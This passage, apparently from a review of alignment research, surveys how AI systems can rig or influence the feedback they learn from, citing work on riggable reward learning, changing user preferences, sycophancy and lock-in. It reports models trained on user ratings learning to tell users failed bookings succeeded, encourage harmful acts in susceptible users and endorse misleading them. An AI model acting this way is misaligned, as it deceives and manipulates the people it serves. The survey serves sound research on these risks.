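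The converse holds only in expectation. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function E(h) after every history, provided the set of possible environments is large enough, as the set of all environments without randomness always is. Both processes make the same behaviour optimal, but the counterpart may use reward functions that nobody had in mind. In the example of the parents who answer independently, the counterpart uses 1.5 times the banker's function minus half the doctor's when both parents would say banker, and an equal mixture of the two functions when they disagree.

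Unriggable learning can still go wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a chess program plays white and earns its reward if white wins, or plays black and earns its reward if black wins. Before the flip, the program can swap the two rewards without swapping the colours. Each reward keeps its 50% chance, so the learning is unriggable. But the program should make the swap, because it would then be rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. By the theorem, some uninfluenceable process also makes losing on purpose optimal. An uninfluenceable process can therefore still assign the wrong reward function to the facts.

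### Doing worse by every standard

Riggable learning has a stranger consequence. Suppose asking the mother now costs one point whichever career is right, perhaps because she lives further away.

| | By the banker's standard | By the doctor's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. But the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, so the child compares the banker's score for asking the mother, which is 9, with the doctor's score for asking the father, which is 1. The child therefore asks the mother, which is certain to score one point lower than asking the father by either standard.

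Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice when it follows its best policy. Whether an agent with a riggable process makes one depends on the rewards at stake. But for every riggable process, there are other reward functions that would make the sacrifice optimal if substituted for the originals, with the structure of the learning unchanged.

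Their remedy is to have the agent learn what it would have learned if it had behaved in some fixed way. Choose a default policy, d, and define

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | d, μ) × P(R | h),

where P(h | d, μ) is the probability that the default policy would produce history h in environment μ. The agent's actual policy doesn't appear, so the new process is uninfluenceable. Imagine telling an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write its own. If the instruction refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody turned the agent on, writing in it achieves nothing.

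Armstrong and colleagues tested this counterfactual construction in a simulated grid of twelve squares. Money lay just above the agent's starting square and a stethoscope just below it. The father stood one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Reaching the money earned 10 points by the banker's standard, reaching the stethoscope earned 1 point by the doctor's, and each move subtracted 0.1. An agent that had asked neither parent gave the two standards equal weight. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action brings in each situation. The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The default policy was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer was the correct one for the counterfactual agent.

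| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent, by its own estimate | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each says either, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both agree, on either answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the mother's answer is already certain, but the ordinary agent still walks to her because the banker's standard becomes official only when it hears her answer. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. In the second row, asking either parent would commit the ordinary agent to the less rewarding career, so it avoids both and takes the money. In the third row, the ordinary agent asks the father because he is closer, and half the time his answer differs from the mother's. In the last row, the learning process is uninfluenceable,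 and the two agents behave identically.

The figure of 2.45 counts as a failure only because the researchers made the mother's answer the correct one. If they had made asking the father the default, the ordinary agent's behaviour in that row would have been ideal. The construction removes the agent's influence, but the designers must still choose whose answer counts and define in advance what it means to ask someone. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Preventing rigging may therefore mean giving up the ability to step in and correct a system, which is one of the main protections against an early mistake.

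On the forum, the counterfactual standard would be how members would have judged messages if the assistant had never moderated any. Nobody can observe that directly, but the operators could approximate it by keeping the assistant out of some sections and asking members there to judge messages, as long as people don't move between sections.

### When the person's own preferences change

The parents in the example have settled answers, and the only problem is which answer the agent hears. People's preferences also change, sometimes because of the system itself. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by extending the standard mathematical description of decisions over time, the Markov decision process. In the standard version, the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, the world moves to a new state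 s′, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers everything that affects how the person evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action now has two kinds of effect:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′,

R_θ(s, a, s′) = the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives that step.

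They define a system as influencing the person if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob at first scores this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further one at +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original views. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such material, even if he came to like it, while the converted Bob would want the system to always show it. No policy is best for both, so the designers have to decide which Bob's preferences count.

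Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. Several fail on an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet but does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but he would then hate being one.

| Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Converting Bob pays from the third step on |
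| The person's at the end | Bob's original objections count for nothing, so converting him pays even in one step |
| The person's at the start | Early views become entrenched, and Derek's assistant keeps him in a life he hates |
| The one the person would have had at each moment without the system | The system can't aim at improving on that path, and may still push Derek |
| The person's at each moment, with any influence forbidden | Doing nothing is often the only permitted policy |
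| The person's at each moment, looking one step ahead | The system shows clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
| That of one "correct" version of the person | Someone must choose the version, and satisfying it may still change the person |
| Every version's, each of which must like the policy at least as much as inaction | For Bob, only inaction qualifies |

The objective in the third row relies on a person's original preferences. This can cause lock-in, where a belief or value has become dominant and is very hard to dislodge, even though it seems a natural way to prevent manipulation. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, the system will keep him one, and if he recovers by chance, it will convert him again. Asking him again from time to time doesn't help much, because the converted Bob will confirm that he wants more of the same. Derek's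 case shows that the same objective can also move people away from where they started.

According to Carroll and colleagues, common training methods resemble some of these objectives. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come closest to the first row. Ordinary RLHF can resemble the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it for a long time resembles the third.

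These examples prove only that each of the eight objectives can fail, but there is reason to expect trouble with others too. If an objective gives weight to preferences that the system can bring about, the system may score better by creating preferences that are easy to satisfy. If the objective gives those preferences no weight, the system will ignore people who have changed their minds for good reasons. An objective could avoid both problems by counting only legitimate changes, but the mathematics doesn't determine which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story about Bob with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable.

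Changing the system's planning horizon doesn't remove the problem either. A longer horizon lets the system use slower forms of influence and gives it more time to benefit from them. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a person with two possible reward functions who can move from the original one to the new one but never back. If the best long-run average score after the change is higher than any available without it, a system that maximises the scores the person gives at each moment will cause the change once its horizon is long enough. A shorter horizon rules out slow influence but leaves out delayed harms, such as those from clickbait.

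A later proposal, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), limits influence instead of banning it. It compares how a person's preferences would develop with the system and under a baseline policy, then caps both the total difference over a period and the shift in any single step. Both caps are necessary, because small shifts could still add up if only single steps were limited. But the caps don't distinguish good influence from bad, so they could restrict a tutor as much as a propagandist. They also require a baseline, and nobody can observe how a person would have developed without a system they use every day. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population, where the structure of people's social connections also matters.

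### Training on users' reactions

Experiments with language models have tested a simpler case, in which a model's answers affect the ratings it is then trained on. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The original version of the model played most of these users. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users rated some of them, and the researchers trained the model towards the well-rated ones.

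The conversations covered emotional support, ticket bookings that failed for technical reasons, advice on whether to try something harmful, and politics. The model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable at first, but harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views.

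The researchers then made only some of the emotional-support users susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in them and answered the other 98% appropriately.

A simplified calculation shows how so few users can have this effect. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer over a candid one by the ratio of their approval rates. Susceptible users approve of 80% of flattering answers, other users approve of 50%, and both groups approve of 60% of candid ones. If the model can't tell the groups apart and 2% of users are susceptible, the overall approval rate for flattery is 50.6%, below the 60% for candor, so flattery fades. It would spread only if more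 than a third of users were susceptible. But if something in the conversation reveals who is susceptible, training can change the answers that group receives separately. Flattery that starts at 5% of those answers reaches 48% after ten rounds and 94% after twenty, however small the group is.

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data to prevent the harm, but this helped little even when the examples made up 75% of the data. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model went from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to discouraging users from booking at all. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change from the original model.

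In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the model can't see what users want. They trained a Qwen model for emotional support, using simulated users' emotional reactions as the reward, and varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the trained models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The community had found half the posters at fault.

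When training included no validation-seekers, the model told about a third of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong, the same as before training. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised that rate by 3 to 4 points. Across the runs with validation-seekers, the rate rose by 11 points for posters who explicitly asked to be told if they were wrong, almost as much as the 13 points for those who didn't ask.

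The model still distinguished posters who were at fault from those who weren't at least as well as before, but it had become more likely to clear both. This is the same kind of error as the forum assistant's misplaced line, where the ranking of cases is sound and only the cut-off has moved. When Zhang and colleagues told the model during training what each user wanted, the result was similar to Williams and colleagues' finding. The model cleared at least 96% of posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and cleared fewer at-fault posters who had other goals.

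So a model may treat a minority of users badly if it can tell what users want, and may become less candid with everybody if it can't. Commercial chatbots are probably somewhere in between, since they learn some things about their users. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes worsened the sycophancy of its 2025 update, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

Both experiments relied on simulated users, and the size of the effects depends on how realistic those users are. Companies have some evidence from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model at Meta partly to earn "Love" reactions, hearts that users attach to about one in a thousand of the chatbot's messages. They compared three versions that differed only in the weight on this goal and tested each on at least a million user requests.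 A small weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, though helpfulness fell only slightly at the smaller weight. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone.

When the researchers pushed this goal too far, the model began ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often attach a heart when they close a conversation, so a warm goodbye is an easy way to get one. The extra reactions might also reflect answers that people liked better, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of the 28% came from each. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chatbot development at a company, describes a similar bias, in which users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, but not to useful clarifying questions. The team decided not to train directly on predicted user reactions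 and now uses them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

Sycophancy in a finished model doesn't prove that user feedback caused it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through every saved stage of several fully open models and found that it arose mainly before preference training, when the models learned from general text and example answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mixed, since one team found sycophancy in models trained only on text and another couldn't reproduce this in OpenAI's models. These findings are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result, because a model can be sycophantic before any training on feedback and become more so when trained on some users' reactions. Zhang and colleagues' comparison is the better test of whether such training increases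 sycophancy because they held the starting model fixed and varied the users.

### Influence without a plan

A system's influence on its feedback can be intended or selected. It is intended if the system represents the fact that an action will change a person's response and takes the action for that reason. It is selected if training makes a behaviour more common because the behaviour happened to earn better ratings. A sceptic might object that the theory of agents that rig their own learning doesn't apply to these systems because none of them plans to change anyone's feedback, but this objection doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of influence.

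Selection is enough to produce the results above. In the calculation about flattery, the model never predicts how a user will react. It sometimes flatters, users approve, and training makes flattery more likely. In Williams and colleagues' work, too, the model found better-rated behaviour only through random variation in its own answers. The Q-learning agents that avoided both parents didn't need to understand parents either. Each kept a table of estimated rewards, and the estimates for asking were lower. Nor does a system need to plan far ahead. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a system that looks only one step ahead still changes what its users think of it.

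Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often endorsed misleading the user for that purpose. This may not show intent, because such text doesn't reliably reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion from it. A better test would change the situation so that flattery no longer earned approval but some unfamiliar behavior did. A system that was planning for approval should switch to the new behavior without more training, while one that flattered out of a habit left over from training should keep doing so at first.

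The sceptic is right that the difference limits what present systems are likely to do. Selection can favour only behaviour that already occurs occasionally and that improves ratings within the period they cover. When Williams and colleagues extended that period to as many as ten steps, harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly, though they attribute this to unstable training. If the forum's assistant makes members slightly more tolerant this year, next year's decisions may get better ratings. But ordinary training credits those ratings to next year's decisions, so it doesn't favour whatever made members more tolerant.

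Developers can close that gap without meaning to. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed its faulty update on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should expose the delayed harms of flattery, but according to Carroll and colleagues' analysis, it could also favour slower forms of influence. The same can happen when developers choose between finished models. Han and colleagues selected Love reactions partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. They propose predicted reactions as one of the checks a new version must pass before release. A company that repeatedly keeps the versions that bring people back selects for anything that brings them back, including gradual changes in what users want from the chatbot.

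## When people's views move with the system's

The messages that the assistant leaves up gradually shape what forum members consider normal, and members' verdicts then go into the assistant's next round of training. Members may take the assistant's decisions as a sign of what the community thinks, while the engineers take members' verdicts as new evidence about respect. Both overlook that the decisions and verdicts have partly shaped each other. This can happen without any incentive to influence people, even if everyone involved is honest.

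### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models this loop with one AI and N − 1 people who all try to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each of them takes a new measurement, which is right on average but contains random error. Each keeps a private estimate, which is the average of their own measurements, and an aggregate estimate, which also includes what they hear from others. The people hear only from the AI, and the AI hears from all the people. They all share only their aggregate estimates, along with how confident they are in them.

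We can count confidence in measurements, so that someone with ten measurements and no other information has a confidence of 10. Trust works as a discount. The AI multiplies each person's stated confidence by λ1, and each person multiplies the AI's by λ2. In every round, then,

person's confidence = own measurements so far + λ2 × AI's confidence in the last round,

AI's confidence = own measurements so far + (N − 1) × λ1 × each person's confidence in the last round.

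The new aggregate estimate is an average of the same inputs with the same weights. This would be a sound way to combine evidence if the sources were independent, but they aren't. When a person reports a measurement to the AI, the AI includes it in its estimate. A round later, the person receives that estimate and adds it to the measurement they already have, so they count the measurement twice. They then report their increased confidence to the AI, which counts the measurement again and passes the result to everyone.

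Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the existing confidence by (N − 1)λ1λ2. This factor is a gain as described earlier, but applied to confidence instead of error. The echo fades if the gain is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The table shows the result for 101 participants after 20 rounds.

| Trust each way | (N − 1)λ1λ2 | A person's confidence, in measurements |
|---|---|---|
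| 0.05 | 0.25 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 120 |
| 0.2 | 4 | about 1,050,000 |

By then the whole group has taken only 2,020 measurements. With 101 participants, trust of 0.1 in each direction is enough to reach the critical value, even though each side discounts the other's confidence by a factor of ten.

Each round adds one measurement to a person's own evidence, but above the critical value it multiplies the echo. In the last row, a person's own 20 measurements carry about 0.002% of the weight, so further measurements hardly change anything. Qiu and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true number if (N − 1)λ1λ2 is at most 1 and never converge to it otherwise. The theorem as printed refers to the private estimate. This must be a slip, because the average of someone's own independent measurements converges to the truth regardless, and the proof defines the error on the aggregate estimate.

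"False" in this theorem means only "not exactly right". In the last row, the aggregate estimate depends mostly on the first few rounds, but it averages across a hundred people, so its typical error is less than a tenth of the random error in one measurement. Someone working alone would need well over a hundred measurements to do as well. Lock-in here makes people much too confident and stops them learning, but their estimate is still close to the truth. It would do more harm if the early measurements shared an error, because averaging wouldn't remove it. If moderators spent the first few months working from guidelines that set the line too high, correcting the guidelines afterwards would make little difference.

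The critical value also depends on the AI adding up people's confidence. If it gave the whole crowd the weight of a single person, λ1 would be 1/(N − 1), and the gain would equal λ2 for any number of people. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a large group less. But standard reward models treat every comparison as separate evidence, which is closer to adding up confidence.

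In principle, the AI could easily remove the double counting by telling each person only what it had learned from the others, and subtracting from each person's report whatever it had told them before. But this requires knowing how much of a person's view came from the AI, and experiments described below suggest that people themselves are poor judges of that.

### Simulated agents and real conversations

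Qiu and colleagues tested the loop with 100 simulated people, each played by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. Their opinions came from a Reddit forum and covered four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had access to the group's opinions but no other evidence. Another model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In one run, the group started in two camps with an average near 0.5 and finished around 0.9.

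The instructions probably contributed to this. They told the agents that the authority was an expert, required them to take an unambiguous stance, and forbade them to call the issue complex. The simulation shows that language models can come to agree through conversation under these conditions. It is weak evidence about how far people's views would move, or whether they would end up at an extreme.

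For evidence about people, the researchers turned to WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader groups above them. They concentrated on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity takes random pairs of concepts and finds the smallest branch that contains both:

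diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size ÷ branch size) ÷ log(tree size).

It equals 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all the same.

The results are mixed. Diversity among these value-laden concepts fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5, while diversity across all concepts fell with both. The researchers also looked at three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model, assuming that newer versions had learned from more recent human data. The trend in value-laden diversity bent downwards at all three, although for one of them the result depended on the measure. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually and controlled for factors such as time and language, diversity fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. On the main measure p was .07, meaning chance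 alone would produce a result at least this strong about 7% of the time, just above the usual cut-off of 5%.

The measure tracks what people talk about rather than what they believe. Two users who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate mention much the same concepts, so the measure would miss a convergence of opinion and could show a loss of diversity where there was none. A change at an update is also far from proof of a loop, because a new version might be better at some tasks and attract different requests. Qiu and colleagues describe this evidence as early-stage and call for randomised experiments, which AI companies are in the best position to run.

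### If there is no true answer

The lock-in model assumes that the measurements give evidence about a true number. For a value such as respect, there may be no true number. If there is no fact about where disrespect begins, a community can't lock in a false belief about it, and the theorem's main conclusion doesn't apply.

But the true number does not appear in either equation for confidence, so the double counting remains. Members would still mistake one opinion heard many times for many separate opinions, and they would be more certain than their separate judgements warrant. Where they settled would also depend on accident, since the same community with different messages in its first month could end up with a different line and be just as sure of it. Someone who thinks that respect is whatever a community agrees it is can consistently object to such an agreement, because members' later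 experience can hardly change it.

The true number could also be defined without assuming moral truth, as the average judgement members would reach from their own experience if they had never heard from the assistant. That is a fact about people, although a difficult one to discover. But in the model this number is fixed, and each new measurement is evidence of it, whatever the AI has said. This fails if a year of reading rude messages changes how a member reacts to the next one, because the assistant's influence has then entered the measurements.

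### Where retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse this situation, in which a prediction changes what it predicts. They give the example of a bank that considers a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. The usual response to changing data is to retrain, and the paper works out where this leads. Write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce while that model is in use. Retraining then chooses

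next θ = the settings with the lowest average loss on data from D(present θ),

where the loss measures how badly a prediction misses. A model is stable if retraining on the data it brings about gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the settings change by one unit. γ is the least curvature of the loss, which measures how firmly the data determines the best settings. β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change by one unit. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. When engineers fit a single line by minimising squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. On the forum, a one-point move in the assistant's line would have to shift the members' line by less than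 a point.

If people react more strongly, or the loss lacks the required shape, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, any prediction of at least one half makes the outcome 0, and any lower prediction makes it 1. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A traffic forecast could behave similarly if every driver took the road it predicted would be clear.

Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) report in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest settles on a stable model in a broader class of problems, and did so faster in their tests. This is another reason to keep old data, besides preventing collapse, but the benefit is limited to reaching a stable model, which may not be a good one.

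The paper illustrates this with a biased coin, an example we can adapt to the forum. Suppose long-standing members call a certain blunt remark disrespectful 60% of the time, and new members do so 40% of the time. The assistant now shows all members its prediction of how likely they are to object, and they lean towards it. Each point the assistant predicts above 50% adds a fifth of a point to the true figure, and each point below 50% subtracts a fifth. For long-standing members, a prediction of 60% raises the true figure to 62%. Retraining raises the prediction to 62%, which raises the true figure to 62.4%, and both eventually settle at 62.5%. New members settle at 37.5%. The assistant has widened the gap between the groups from 20 points to 25, but an accuracy check on current data would find nothing wrong, because every prediction now matches the true figure.

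Even the model with the lowest possible loss isn't the one that members should want, because it pushes the groups further apart than the stable model does. In this example, it predicts 66.7% for long-standing members, but this brings the true figure to only 63.3%. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.2333 compared with 0.2344), because one-sided opinions are easier to predict, and that more than offsets the error from exaggerating.

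Perdomo and colleagues also prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. The two are therefore close when people's reactions are weak. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, treats convergence and closeness to the optimum as separate questions. Neither result shows whether people's views have changed for the better, since "optimal" means only that the model best predicts whatever views people end up with.

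The theory probably understates how long influence lasts. It assumes that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when it is used or what came before it. Under that assumption, the forum could restore its members' old reactions by bringing back the old assistant. In practice, members who have got used to insults may stay used to them.

### Experiments on people

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder and half happier, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on their 5,000 answers, and it classified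 65% of new sets as "more sad".

The network enlarged the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers replaced those answers with accurate labels and introduced a 3-point bias, the trained network also had a 3-point bias. When they used random labels with the same bias, the network answered "more sad" every time. If nothing in an image helps to predict the label, the best guess is always the more common label, however slight its lead. A moderation assistant could face the same problem with borderline messages, because people's verdicts on them are the least consistent.

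The researchers then had 50 new people judge sets of faces, showing them the network's answer after they gave their own. Before this, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Over 300 trials with the network, they did so 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last block. People gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they had learned the bias and weren't just copying.

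Other groups of 50 went through the same procedure with different partners or with false information about who the partner was.

| Partner | Answered "more sad", from the first block to the last | Changed their answer when the partner disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI, described as AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 33% |
| AI, described as a person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 17% |
| People, described as AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 32% |
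| People, described as people | no significant change | 11% |

The average in the last row was 51.5%, compared with 50.6% beforehand, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .48). In the lock-in model's terms, the label changed how much people trusted their partner, and the choice of partner changed what they learned. Trusting the AI did more damage because it was more biased than the people.

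The bias grew from 3 points among the first participants to 11 points among the last, more than tripling in one pass through the loop. This is consistent with a gain above 1, but the researchers didn't train a second network on the new answers, so we don't know whether another pass would have increased the bias again. Without an AI partner, the participants' small initial bias disappeared as they practised.

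Another experiment asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, with help from three algorithms. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one made random errors. The biased algorithm raised people's own estimates by about 2 points, and the random one had no significant effect on their bias. The correct algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, so the same kind of learning can also correct people. Participants believed that the correct algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, though the two influences were equally strong. This suggests that asking people which of their opinions came from an AI would be an unreliable way to remove the echo.

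The tasks with faces and dots have correct answers, but most questions about values don't. The study's last experiment is closer to a social judgement. The image generator Stable Diffusion produced white men 85% of the time when asked for photographs of a financial manager. Before and after seeing such images, participants chose which of six people, who differed in race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose white men more often after seeing the images, whereas participants who had seen abstract patterns didn't.

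Other studies test parts of the loop. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on a policy issue. It also cites a case of influence that most people would consider an improvement. Costello and colleagues found that short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effects lasted at least two months.

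The mental health article *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattering answers can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, while increasing their trust in the AI and their dependence on it. If so, people's trust rises when the AI agrees with them, which is also when its answers give them the least new information. The lock-in model instead treats trust as a fixed discount.

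Qiu and colleagues cite many studies that find echo chambers in recommender systems, an older technology, and several that don't. They say that systematic reviews have yet to reach a definite conclusion. Chatbots may be more or less prone to creating echo chambers than recommenders are. A recommender tailors its choices to each user, while most chatbots learn from all users together, which is more likely to make groups converge than diverge.

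A loop can also form within a single conversation, without retraining. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, describes how a chatbot's earlier guesses about a user stay in the conversation and influence how it interprets the next message. In Yao's invented example, an exhausted user repeatedly refuses to finish a report, and the chatbot treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write it. When the user gives in, the chatbot's interpretation appears to have been right. The paper is conceptual and has no data, but it cites a simulation by Chandra and colleagues in which even a perfectly rational user could gradually come to believe something false.

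### Assistants that hold people to their past

In the experiments on faces, the AI pulled people towards its own bias. An assistant with no bias of its own could still affect people by pulling them back towards what they used to think. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* studies this possibility with equations and simulations. Each person has a personal assistant that keeps a running estimate of the person's values. Circumstances also change, and the model assumes that at any time some set of values suits them best. Leaving out random variation and the influence of friends,

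change in the person's values = α × (assistant's estimate − person's values) + w × (best values − person's values),

change in the assistant's estimate = λ × (person's values − assistant's estimate).

α is the assistant's pull, w is how fast people learn from their circumstances, and λ is how fast the assistant updates. The paper calls α "alignment strength", on the assumption that people trust an assistant more, and so let it influence them more, when it follows their values closely.

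If the best values move at a steady speed v, the person eventually trails them by v(α + λ)/(λw), and the assistant trails the person by v/λ. The paper's standard settings are α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. The following results use these settings for a forum where the most suitable line for disrespect moves by 0.1 points a week.

| Assistant's pull, α | Person trails the best line by | Assistant trails the person by |
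|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 points | 1 point |
| 0.1 | 4 points | 1 point |
| 0.4 | 10 points | 1 point |

The last column never changes, so a person who judges the assistant by how well it fits their own values finds it exactly as good when its estimate and their values are both ten points behind as when both are two behind. The paper calls this a "trust trap". In the model, the chance that people use the assistant depends only on the distance between its estimate and their values, so they keep relying on it while both fall behind. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides some of the remaining distance.

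After a sudden change in circumstances, the pull delays recovery. With these settings and no influence from friends, a person without an assistant recovers halfway in about 14 steps. An assistant with a pull of 0.1 raises this to about 25 steps, and one with a pull of 0.5 raises it to about 80. The paper describes people in one simulation with the stronger pull as trapped, but that run lasted only 150 steps, and in these equations people eventually catch up if circumstances stay still. In a world that keeps changing, though, such a long delay may be as bad as being trapped.

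People also help create the circumstances they adapt to, for example through the institutions they support. The paper models this by letting the best values move towards the population's average. If institutions respond as quickly as individuals learn, this slows social change to half its original speed even without assistants. With assistants, a pull of 0.1 slows it to a third, and a pull of 0.4 to a sixth. The paper calls this "double stagnation", because people adapt more slowly to a society that is also changing more slowly.

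Any fixed pull above zero leaves some harm from falling behind the values that best suit the circumstances, but an assistant that updates faster reduces it. The paper also proposes a pull that weakens whenever the person falls behind and recovers once they have caught up. To build this, designers would have to know which values are best. Nobody can measure that directly, so the paper suggests that designers would have to rely on indirect signals.

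A more basic problem is that the model treats every change in circumstances as one that people should follow. If a society begins to reward cruelty, an assistant that holds people to their earlier values protects them, but in the model this counts as a failure to adapt. The paper acknowledges that its model can't distinguish useful change from harmful change. It also includes no data from people, so it remains unknown how strongly a real assistant holds its users to their earlier values.

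## How the meaning of a value concept changes gradually

Suppose forum members marked 20% of messages as disrespectful last year and mark 30% this year, although people are writing the same kinds of messages. The engineers who retrain the assistant see only the rise. At least four changes in the members could explain it, and each calls for a different response.

### Four changes that look alike

The word "disrespectful" may have come to cover different cases. Members might now consider it disrespectful to dig up someone's old posts and quote them in an argument, which nobody used to mind. Or they may mean the same thing by the word but believe something new about the messages. If they learn that a harmless-looking phrase is an ethnic slur in another country, they will start marking it because they already thought slurs were disrespectful. They may also care more and report messages they used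 to scroll past. Or only the cut-off may have moved, perhaps because of a new guideline to mark a message when in doubt.

| What changed | Test |
|---|---|
| Which cases the word covers | Members judge old messages again, with all the facts spelled out, and reverse their verdicts on one kind |
| Beliefs about the cases | People who haven't heard about the slur reverse their verdicts once someone tells them |
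| How much people care | Members give the same verdicts on old messages but want more done about them |
| Only the cut-off | Members rank old messages in the same order but call more of them disrespectful |

When members move their cut-off for applying a word, the word's meaning may also change. It covers more cases if they lower the cut-off in everyday conversation, but if they lower it only on the forum's reporting form, they have just changed how they fill in the form. The operators could find out which has happened by asking members about old messages in a survey whose answers have no consequences.

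Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a moved cut-off from a changed ability to tell cases apart. It starts from the hit rate, here the share of disrespectful messages that someone marks, and the false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable ones they mark. With z converting each share into standard deviations on a bell curve,

ability to tell cases apart = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

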